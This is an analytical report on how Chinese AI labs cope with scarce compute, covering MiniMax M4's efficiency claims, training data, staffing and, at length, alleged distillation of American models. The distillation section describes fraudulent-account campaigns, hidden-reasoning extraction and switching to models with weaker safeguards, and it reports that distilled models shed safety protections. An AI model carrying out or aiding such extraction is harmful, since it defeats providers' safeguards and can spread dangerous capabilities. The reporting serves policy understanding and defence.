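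### MiniMax M4 and the 55-fold gain

MiniMax designed M4, released on 3 December 2026, around China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory. As a model processes an input, it stores intermediate results for each token to avoid recalculating them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the input and can fill much of a chip's memory.

According to MiniMax, M4 needs a quarter as much cache per token as the previous version, partly because all 128 attention heads share the same stored keys and values. MiniMax also moved most of the cache to solid-state drives, which are cheap but slow. To avoid waiting for them, M4 selects the blocks each layer will need two layers in advance, and the drives deliver the data while the chip is still calculating. MiniMax says the new attention design made the model 4.48 times as fast at reading and eight times as fast at writing. DeepSeek is working on the same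 problem, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a more compressed cache reduces the demand on both kinds of memory, in a model that performs substantially better than V4-Flash.

MiniMax also reduced the compute it needed for reinforcement learning. In one software engineering test, it penalised long reasoning and extra rounds of work together, which cut the model's output by about 20%. When it merged its specialist models into one, it trained first on the opening part of long tasks, then gradually included more of each task. The merged model matched the specialists after about 40% of the chip-hours that training on complete tasks would have taken, 雷峰网 reports.

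Yan told an audience in Shanghai on 6 December that M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months, according to Chi and Xu. Their article doesn't define "overall efficiency" or give the task, input length or chips. 钛媒体's *MiniMax的加减法，CEO闫俊杰首谈M4背后技术经验及工程优化* covers the same talk and reports a fivefold gain in the reinforcement learning system's throughput over the same two months. One number may be a mistake, or they may measure different things. Even the fivefold gain is hard to reconstruct, because the two improvements 钛媒体 lists, 50% and 20%, combine to only a 1.8-fold gain.

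Whichever number is right, it most likely measures how much work MiniMax's system does in a given time. A gain of 55 times is conceivable for very long inputs, where attention makes up nearly all the work. It would not mean that MiniMax can now train an equally good model with 1/55 of the compute.

MiniMax's training runs seem to have grown. M2 had 9.8 billion active parameters and trained on 29.2 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If M4 trained on the same amount of text, its pre-training took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly seven times as much. MiniMax then used a further 20% of that amount for reinforcement learning, which would be more than M2's entire pre-training took. Yan gave M4 only 50 out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint.

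MiniMax's comparison with Nvidia also needs careful reading, because it uses a different model on each chip. MiniMax says that M4 on Huawei's Ascend 950DT produces three times as much output per chip as Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, when each user gets 100 tokens per second. This is an impressive result for M4's design, since the 950DT has half the GB300's memory and 13% of its peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic. But Yan himself says M4 would run about three times as fast on more advanced chips.

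### Can efficiency make up for less compute?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether labs with a tenth of their rivals' compute can compete at the frontier. Anthropic, for example, spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A more efficient method narrows such a gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one, because if both become twice as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

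#### Methods spread

Chinese labs publish many of their methods, so richer rivals can use them too, and outsiders try them quickly. *Native Position Reindexing for Sparse Attention* (2026) describes an attempt, within months of MiniMax's paper, to fit MiniMax's kind of sparse attention to OLMo-3, an open American model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers then switched to a different method, so copying isn't always straightforward.

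Chinese labs can also copy methods developed abroad. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months, some with several times less compute. Epoch AI doubts that copying is enough to close a tenfold gap in compute. A lab that copies a method still has to train a new model with it, which might take three months, and its rivals keep improving in the meantime. American labs also publish less, so they probably gain more from the exchange of ideas.

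#### Small tests may mislead

Most of the savings described above come from models far smaller than a flagship.

| Method | Reported gain | Compute for the largest test run | Compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon (Moonshot) | 48% less compute | About 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1/25,000 |
| Sparse attention from the start (DeepSeek) | Attention up to 6–9 times as fast | About 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1/2,000 |
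| Smaller experts (MiniMax) | Higher scores for equal compute | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1/1,600 |
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot) | Writing up to 6 times as fast | 2.5 × 10²² FLOP | 1/400 |
| 8-bit training (DeepSeek) | Up to twice the arithmetic speed | About 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1/90 |

MiniMax-Text-01, an earlier MiniMax model, mixed full attention with a kind that needs less compute. During development, such models seemed to match full attention on standard benchmarks, but at a larger scale they were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The M2 report adds that MiniMax developed substitute measures to catch such problems early, but didn't trust them to hold for larger models or new kinds of task.

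Epoch AI points out, however, that some inventions save more compute as training runs grow, including the Transformer, the basic design of modern language models. A lab with little compute therefore saves less from them than its rivals with more compute do.

#### Finding methods takes compute

A lab needs compute to find out which ideas work. MiniMax tested its sliding-window variants on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens each, and rejected them all. By the usual formula, training a model of M2's size on one trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²² FLOP, so ten such tests would have used about a third as much compute as M2's final run. A lab with ten times the compute can run many more of these tests, or run larger ones that give more reliable results.

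A company with more money can hire more of the researchers who find ways to get more from the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed many of the most important innovations, such as reasoning models.

#### The case for scarcity

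Supporters of the efficiency route reply that a shortage changes what researchers work on. Yan argued that extreme efficiency saves money and is also a precondition for advancing the frontier, according to 凤凰网's *闫俊杰复盘MiniMax一年* (2026). Epoch AI accepts part of this argument, on the grounds that a lab short of compute has good reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, whereas a lab with a huge training run loses more if an untested idea fails.

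A company with plenty of high-bandwidth memory has less reason to develop a system like M4's, which uses solid-state drives, and gains less from copying it. Methods that save this kind of memory may therefore help Chinese labs more than American ones, as Epoch AI's argument requires. But they mainly help with inference and reinforcement learning. Pre-training on shorter inputs depends more on arithmetic, where savings help rich and poor labs about equally.

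Chinese labs seem to have made up for some of their compute disadvantage. Epoch AI previously estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, while the training compute of frontier models grew four- to fivefold. Combined, these trends are equivalent to increasing compute about 13-fold each year. At that pace, a lab with a tenfold disadvantage should be about 11 months behind, but Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, the lag expected from a four- to fivefold disadvantage. The estimate is crude because the growth rates are from before 2025 and the true compute gap may be much wider than tenfold.

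Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, although a big breakthrough could change that. DeepSeek doesn't seem to expect efficiency to be enough either, since its report on V4.1-Flash says that further progress depends on scaling up data, model size and reinforcement learning together. Training on the outputs of stronger models is the most promising of the ways to catch up that Epoch AI considers, because it helps lagging labs much more than leading ones.

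## Training data and learning from rivals' models

Chinese developers seem to pre-train on far less text than the leading American labs. They can generate more text with their own models, which takes a lot of compute, or train on answers from American models. OpenAI and Anthropic say several Chinese companies have collected such answers without permission, and Anthropic puts the number in the tens of millions.

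### Web text and platform data

Chinese makes up a small part of the public web. In Common Crawl, a free archive that many developers train on, about 5% of pages are in Chinese and more than 40% in English. Much of what people in China write is inside apps such as WeChat, where outside crawlers mostly can't reach it. Nobody seems to have published a good measure of the amount or quality of usable Chinese text.

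The shortage of Chinese text is probably not a serious obstacle, because companies can also train on other languages. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 119 languages, and code and mathematics are much the same across languages. Chinese text matters most for knowledge about China.

The large groups also have data from their own products. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users, according to *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响* (陈 and 高, 2026). In July, co-founder Zhang Yiming told staff to pool the resources of Doubao, Volcano Engine (the cloud unit) and Feishu (the office software) to give ByteDance an advantage in data and computing for AI coding.

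So far that advantage seems small. According to the published text of a December speech by Zhu Wenjia of ByteDance's Seed team, the leading foreign labs get more high-value data back from their users. One likely reason is that professional programmers give a coding agent long tasks and correct its mistakes, which is much more useful for training than the many short questions people ask a free chatbot.

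### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is text that a model generates for use in training. Some of it is existing text in new words. Moonshot tested this kind of rewriting before training Kimi K2. A model answered 28.9% of short factual questions correctly after one pass over ten rewritten versions of a text, compared with 23.8% after ten passes over the original. Alibaba said it had used its earlier models, including ones that specialised in mathematics and code, to generate trillions of tokens for Qwen3.

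Foreign labs may do this on a much larger scale. Citing industry conjecture, Zhu said they may pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic. If the figure is right, they use about six times as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro (33 trillion tokens) or Alibaba for Qwen3-Max (36 trillion).

Most synthetic text isn't good enough to keep. Producing 100 trillion usable tokens may require generating around 1,000 trillion, by the Seed team's estimate in Yicai Global. With a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, that would take:

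2 × (49 × 10⁹) × (1,000 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about ten times the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train the model. Ten thousand H100s would need more than nine months at 40% utilisation, and longer in practice, because chips usually do less arithmetic per second when generating text than when training a model. A model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Flash would need about a quarter as much compute, but its text might be worse.

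A company that runs out of good text can generate more, but only if it has enough chips. If it keeps one in ten of the tokens it generates, each usable token takes 20 FLOP per active parameter to produce. Training on that token takes another 6 if the model being trained is the same size as the one that generated it. The total is more than four times the compute needed to train on a token from the web. The larger dataset also makes the training run longer. Pre-training a model the size of Qwen3.8-Max on 200 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵ on 36 trillion.

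Chinese companies can generate training data on Chinese chips and at many separate sites, because generating text is inference. Chinese models were processing about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, so 1,000 trillion tokens is about a week's worth. However, those daily totals include input text, which takes less chip time to process than output takes to generate, and chips used to generate training data are unavailable to serve customers.

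### How distillation works

Distillation trains a model on synthetic data from a stronger one. The stronger "teacher" model answers a large number of prompts, and the "student" model learns to reproduce the answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body that American labs founded, describes distillation as a cheap way to transfer skills between models. Most large developers use it to make small models from their own big ones.

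In the best-known early version of distillation, from 2015, the student model was a classifier that learned from the probability the teacher model gave to every possible category. The equivalent for a language model is the probability of every possible next token. Customers of a commercial model usually get only the text it writes, so they learn much less from each answer. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026) questions whether what Chinese companies are accused of doing fits the established meaning of distillation.

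A model can still learn a lot from text alone. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 800,000 examples, most of which it had produced with its own reasoning model, R1. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, fairly close to R1's 79.8%. The same Qwen model solved only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

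The most valuable text is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because it shows the student model each step. OpenAI found that students trained on a teacher's exact reasoning did better on coding and defensive security tasks than students trained on summaries of it, even after some reinforcement learning, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

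A stronger model can also write practice tasks, grade a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning, or clean up training data, even if the student doesn't imitate it.

Distillation can't replace pre-training. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the student's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the developer can get and how much compute it has for training. A small or badly trained student will copy the form of an expert answer and still get the content wrong. It also won't learn facts that never appear in the teacher's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the teacher's safeguards against misuse don't carry over, and that a student can gain dangerous skills in biology or hacking even from exchanges that contain little about either.

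### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September it reported much larger numbers and named more companies. The daily averages in the table are its September totals divided by the number of days.

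| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
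| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – | – |

SenseTime is the seventh company in the September report. Anthropic says it bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Meituan are not among the seven. They may not have distilled Claude, or they may have done so without Anthropic detecting it.

CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June of collecting 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that this campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, so it overlaps with the September figure and the two shouldn't be added.

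The totals overstate how much training data the companies got. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, according to Anthropic, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure. Anthropic says Alibaba did train on Claude's reasoning for Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7, but doesn't mention Qwen3.8-Max or Qwen4-Max.

Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Some of the requests contained names, passwords or company documents. If this is true, customers who had chosen a Chinese model were unknowingly sending confidential data to an American company.

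#### Attribution

Anthropic says it matched accounts to companies with "high confidence", using internet addresses, technical details of the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, tips from other companies. In February it said it had traced accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and that some details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans, and that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

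These details would be hard to explain as coincidence, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic hasn't published the logs behind them. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject and campaigns for tighter export controls.

OpenAI has released less. In February it sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). It told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, Just Security reports. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but gave no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’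 encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

#### Replies

The Chinese government has given the fullest reply. On 9 September, a day after three US agencies published a warning about distillation, its commerce ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate, but complains of fake accounts, broken terms of service and use from China, where it doesn't sell Claude. The ministry's defence of the technique doesn't address those complaints.

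The companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Moonshot did not answer questions from CyberScoop in July, and initially did not answer questions from Reuters in November.

### Safeguards and their effect

Anthropic and OpenAI have since made their models harder to distil. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and Anthropic blocks requests that look like part of a campaign and asks some users to prove their identity. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, describes a similar mix of training, detection and enforcement. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers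 may find methods that OpenAI didn't test, so the real success rate could be higher.

Some evidence suggests that rivals' safeguards against distillation are slowing Chinese labs down. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed the company's work, and that it had started distilling Google and Meta models instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Another source partly blamed the safeguards for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Both sources are anonymous, and labs that are behind schedule might prefer to blame rivals' safeguards for their delays.

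Moonshot's reported switch also shows the limits of what two companies can do alone. Anthropic says Z.ai similarly gave up trying to learn hacking skills from Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. A company can also buy saved conversations from resellers, as SenseTime allegedly did. Uren doubts that the United States can stop the trade. But the safeguards still make distillation less useful if companies have to settle for weaker models or for saved conversations that lack the model's reasoning.

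They also have a downside for honest customers. O'Shei argues that users need to see a model's reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong, and that hiding it lets mistakes continue for longer.

### Why ByteDance says it won't distil

Zhang told ByteDance's Seed team in July that it would not rely on distillation, according to TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026). 陈 and 高 report that he argued distillation only copies what Claude can already do, so a company can keep getting closer but will find it very hard to overtake. He also said he could accept Seed's models being behind for a while.

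Zhu gave two more reasons in December. He expects distillation to become less useful because future models may do more of their thinking in internal numbers instead of readable text, leaving less for others to copy. His main worry is that distillation hides whether a team's own work is good. If Seed added a few trillion tokens of distilled data in post-training, its model would quickly get much better, but researchers could not tell whether they had improved pre-training. They would also learn little about making their own data, because they would not know how the other lab had made it.

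This second argument is stronger than Zhang's, because a company that never learns what makes pre-training work has little to build on once its rivals close off their models. The weakness in Zhang's is that a student model can go on to reinforcement learning after distillation and may end up better than its teacher.

ByteDance's Seed team is building its own systems for collecting and filtering data, buying data legally, and planning a much larger model. To concentrate its resources, ByteDance has not invested in any other general-purpose AI developer. According to 邓 and 张, Zhu accepts that the company could suffer badly if it falls behind. ByteDance can take that risk more easily than Moonshot or Z.ai because its other businesses make billions of dollars in profit.

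Outsiders can't verify that Seed has kept to the policy, or whether it distilled rivals' models before July. Anthropic's reports don't contradict it.

### How much of Chinese performance comes from distillation?

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats it as part of China's response to its shortage of computing power. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

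The amount of data is large enough to improve a model. Anthropic doesn't say how long the exchanges were. If Claude wrote an average of 2,000 tokens in each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 300 billion tokens. At 10,000 tokens each, they would contain 1.5 trillion, close to the few trillion that Zhu says would quickly improve a model. DeepSeek got its big gain in mathematics from only 800,000 examples. Anthropic also found significant gains in its research from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected.

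The companies' targets fit as well, since they concentrated on coding, tool use and long tasks, where Chinese models improved quickly in 2026. Separately, The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that eight researchers published signs that Moonshot may have obtained American models' hidden reasoning, and also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Other evidence suggests that distillation played a smaller role. Even 1.5 trillion tokens is about 4% of the text Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen3-Max, and the companies still had to build strong base models for the distilled data to be useful. Chinese labs have also made important advances of their own. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, to reason using reinforcement learning and no worked examples. This raised its score on the same mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%.

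The reported volumes don't match the companies' results very well either. Xiaomi had the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's table, yet in September its MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the top open-weight model on a widely used index. Alibaba had more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but Qwen4-Max ranks below Kimi K3.1 Pro on office work. Anthropic's reported total grew about twelvefold between February and September, but the average Chinese lag on Epoch AI's index hardly changed. These comparisons are weak because Anthropic may have got better at detecting campaigns, and distillation may have kept the lag from growing as American labs added compute.

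ByteDance's Seed2.0 got a muted response in February, while models from Z.ai and Moonshot, both of which Anthropic accuses of distillation, were clearly ahead in coding, according to 陈 and 高. The gap would make sense if distillation helped a lot with coding, but ByteDance had also paid less attention to coding than its rivals.

Distillation therefore probably explains a good deal of Chinese models' skill at coding and agentic work, but much less of their general knowledge and ability, which come mainly from pre-training. Only the companies could measure its share precisely, by training the same base model with and without the distilled data. Models due in 2027 will allow a rougher estimate, because their developers will have had less access to American models' reasoning. If those models fall further behind in coding than in other areas, that reduced access is a likely cause. A wider gap in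 every area could just as easily come from the loss of rented chips.

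## Job advertisements and statements by staff

Companies that won't publish their chip counts still have to tell job applicants what the work involves, and their executives and researchers sometimes speak frankly at conferences and on earnings calls. Most of those who have spoken name computing power as a major constraint, but they rarely give numbers and have reasons to slant their accounts of the shortage.

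### What six companies advertised for

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examines advertisements by ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, collected from the companies' careers sites on 23 June 2026. It does not cover Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Meituan or Xiaomi.

ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up its main inference software using CUDA and another Nvidia library, so it clearly still ran models on Nvidia chips. It also wanted people who knew Chinese chips. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models.

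Some start-ups seem to be planning their own data centres. MiniMax advertised for graduates to help build them, and DeepSeek advertised for someone to work at one in Inner Mongolia. Moonshot was looking for staff to buy cloud computing and combine it with computing centres of its own.

ByteDance and Alibaba had much broader research aims than most of the start-ups. Both advertised jobs in robotics, wearable devices and AI for science, and Alibaba was also hiring someone to develop a voice assistant for cars. DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrated on language models and products built on them. DeepSeek had only 47 openings, one of them in sales.

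Job advertisements from Chinese labs asked for 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at four leading American labs. But the Chinese average includes campus recruitment openings, nearly a fifth of the engineering total, as requiring no experience. Among advertisements that gave a number of years, the Chinese average was 3.4. The remaining difference is partly deliberate, since DeepSeek's chief executive says he hires for ability over experience and ByteDance has a recruitment programme for students and recent graduates. Companies also tend to approach senior researchers directly, so the advertisements probably make the teams look less experienced than they are.

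#### What an advertisement can't prove

A job advertisement is good evidence of the skills a company wants, but it doesn't show whether the company filled the job or how many chips the employee will work with. It can also be promotional. Z.ai told applicants that it had trained its GLM-Image model entirely on Chinese chips, although it had built the larger part of the model from an existing language model.

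Wu and colleagues found no job advertisements that mentioned computing rented abroad, yet Moonshot reportedly relied on foreign data centres to develop Kimi K3, which came out three weeks after they collected the data. Advertisements probably omit this because an engineer needs to know the software, not who owns the data centre. The lack of such advertisements is therefore no evidence that a company trains its models in China.

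The number of advertisements is also hard to interpret. ByteDance posted more new AI jobs than any other Chinese technology company in the first ten months of 2025, according to an AI-generated summary of Caixin Global's *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). That could mean its teams were growing, people were leaving, or both.

### Forecasts at Tsinghua University

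At the AGI-Next summit at Tsinghua University in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at "below 20 percent". He added that even 20% was very optimistic (Liu, *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*).

Lin also said American labs had ten to 100 times as much computing power, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). He said OpenAI and others could put huge amounts of it into next-generation research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to meet daily demand. His range fits the outside estimates of the largest training runs, but it is so wide that it would be hard to contradict. As head of a research team, he also had an interest in arguing that research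 got too little computing power.

eWeek attributes the estimate of under 20% to researchers from several companies, but not everyone at the summit was so pessimistic. Yao Shunyu, who had recently become Tencent's chief AI scientist, said the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. He pointed to electric cars, where Chinese companies had quickly caught up and gone on to lead. Yao was building a team at the time, and optimism helps with recruitment.

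Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, warned that the gap might be widening because American companies had many unreleased models. Six weeks later, Anthropic's staff were using one such model, Claude Mythos Preview. Measurements from the first half of 2026 show a steady lag, but they mostly cover released models, so they can't settle whether Tang was right.

Yao also saw a problem that more chips would not fix. He said Chinese teams were expert at getting the most out of a few processors but lacked the "risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm".

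### Statements to investors, customers and staff

Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said on an earnings call on 18 November 2026 that the remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China". On the same call, Tencent's chief strategy officer said he saw no effect on the company's cloud business, which mainly runs inference. Lau also predicted that the controls would speed up the development of China's chip industry.

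The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that T-Head's current chips could fully support the training of even "ultra-large-scale" models, Ganglani reports. But he expected the American rules to affect products in 2027 and said cloud growth could slow to between 30% and 45%. He said T-Head would increase production in 2027 or 2028, which would give Alibaba more control over how quickly it developed new models. That suggests the company doesn't yet have enough of these chips.

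Both companies gave shareholders a reason for slower model development while reassuring cloud customers. The two messages are compatible because the first is about training and the second is mainly about inference. Neither company said how many more chips it needed or how long the delay would last.

At a company event on 6 December, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the M4 model 50 out of 100, blamed limited computing power, and promised a stronger version soon. A low mark is unusual at a product launch, but it makes the model's efficiency more impressive and leaves room for the next release. Writing for the state-run Global Times, Chi and Xu used his remarks to open an article about progress on Chinese chips.

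ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff at a company-wide meeting on 6 August that leading foreign models had extended their lead over ByteDance's in language, according to DoNews' *梁汝波挂帅Seed* (2026). The article doesn't report that he blamed chips.

A company that complains of a computing shortage may hope for more patience from investors, or for import approvals and other help from Beijing. It also has a strong incentive to stress success to customers. Because executives at different companies share these incentives, agreement among several of them that computing is short is weaker evidence than it seems. The chip counts and the rationing of AI services in spring 2026 are better evidence of a shortage.

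Liang's admission, Yao's comment about risk and Yan's view that poor organisation had spoiled MiniMax's previous model deserve more weight than remarks that blame Washington, because all three reflect badly on the speakers' own companies or industry. They suggest that some problems would remain even if the companies had enough chips.

### Departures and reorganisations

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all reorganised their model teams in 2026. The evidence for individual changes ranges from public statements to rumours.

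| Company | Change in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Justin Lin left Qwen in March | His own public post |
| Alibaba | Yu Bowen, head of Qwen's post-training, left the same day | Chinese press report |
| Alibaba | Dayiheng Liu became head of the Qwen language models by September | Two employees; Alibaba's conference programme |
| Alibaba | Zhou Hao, the new head of post-training, left in November | Online article, which Alibaba denies |
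| ByteDance | Liang Rubo took charge of Seed's model division in December | Email to all staff, published by the press |
| ByteDance | About 70 people left Seed within a year | Press counts from unnamed sources |
| Tencent | Yao Shunyu took charge of all Hunyuan models in July | Company announcement |
| Tencent | The former head of Hunyuan's multimodal department will probably change roles | One unnamed source |

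#### Qwen

Pan and Chen of Reuters reported on the day Lin resigned that he was the third senior member of the Qwen team to leave in 2026. Cheng reported in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* that Alibaba held an emergency staff meeting about 12 hours after Lin's announcement, and that Wu spoke at it.

Lin gave no reason for resigning. Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, suggested that Lin left because Alibaba had put a recruit from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen, but could not confirm this. A day later, Alibaba told staff that Wu and two technology chiefs would coordinate a task force to speed up model development, according to Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026).

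Several more reorganisations followed. The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* then reported, citing two employees, that Dayiheng Liu had been appointed to the post. Liu had worked on Qwen for years and was already running its pre-training when Lin left. That continuity may help explain why the upheaval did so little visible damage. Alibaba released new flagship models in May, August and November.

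Lin also stayed in China, where he founded Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai start-up whose backers include Tencent, according to China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026).

The report of Zhou Hao's departure is a reason to be careful with such news. Alibaba called it a fabrication, pointed out that the article had misspelled Zhou's name and said it would sue, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). Employers have reasons to deny such reports, but a false denial about such a prominent researcher would probably soon be exposed.

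#### Seed

In April, Chinese media reported that more than 70 people had left ByteDance's Seed team within a year, about 30 of them for AI infrastructure jobs at Tencent, according to a list of headlines on DoNews. In December, DoNews still gave a figure of nearly 70 for "the past year", so that count was probably at least eight months out of date. The number of departures is also hard to judge without knowing the team's size.

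ByteDance has recruited heavily too. Wu Yonghui, who ran Seed until December, came from Google DeepMind, and other recruits came from Qwen and DeepSeek. *AI人事变阵* (吴, 2026) reports that ByteDance introduced an incentive known as "Doubao shares" to keep its staff, but doesn't give their value. Outsiders know little about pay at these companies, though Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn much less at DeepSeek than at OpenAI and Anthropic. Several of Seed's core researchers joined Meta or Apple in 2025.

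In August ByteDance reorganised Seed's language model work into four departments: pre-training data, reinforcement learning, post-training for work and post-training for chat. It added a fifth in October for safety and alignment, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026).

ByteDance's CEO, Liang Rubo, took direct charge of its AI models on 8 December, and Wu Yonghui and other senior researchers now report to him, according to TechNode's *ByteDance CEO Liang Rubo takes charge of AI models in major restructuring* (2026). In an email, Liang wrote that ByteDance should share more of its computing, models and data between products. The Information's *ByteDance CEO Takes Direct Control of AI Division* describes the move as part of an attempt to catch up with Moonshot and DeepSeek. Both have far less money than ByteDance, so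 it can't have fallen behind them for lack of money.

#### Hunyuan

Tencent has concentrated its model work under Yao, who joined from OpenAI in September 2025. It closed its ten-year-old AI Lab in March 2026 and moved some of the staff to Hunyuan. In July it merged the teams working on language with those working on images, video and other media, which had worked in parallel since April 2025, according to 智东西's *姚顺雨，完成腾讯混元组织大一统* (2026).

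The merger didn't end competition inside Tencent. 吴 reports that the WeChat team trains its own model, WeLM, for an assistant that sends some difficult questions to DeepSeek. A cheaper model designed for WeChat makes commercial sense, but training two sets of models divides the company's researchers and chips.

Many Tencent employees don't want to rely on the company's Hunyuan models. On 26 November Tencent told staff that Hy4 would become their default model in January and that they would have to apply for quotas to use outside models. Many objected and gave examples of how this would hinder their work. Tencent apologised and dropped the plan on 4 December, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Just Apologized to Employees and Scrapped Plans to Restrict External AI* (2026). The protest suggests that Hy4 is not yet good enough for everything employees do, though some may simply have disliked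 the quotas.

### Travel limits on researchers

A Chinese regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 allows exit bans on people deemed to endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026) describes the bans more narrowly, as applying to citizens who have broken rules such as those on export controls and technology transfers.

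The evidence that Beijing restricts AI researchers in particular comes from anonymous sources. They told Bloomberg that some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed permission to go abroad. Newtalk reports that by late September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Bloomberg's sources did not describe a blanket ban, and it is unclear how many people the restrictions affect.

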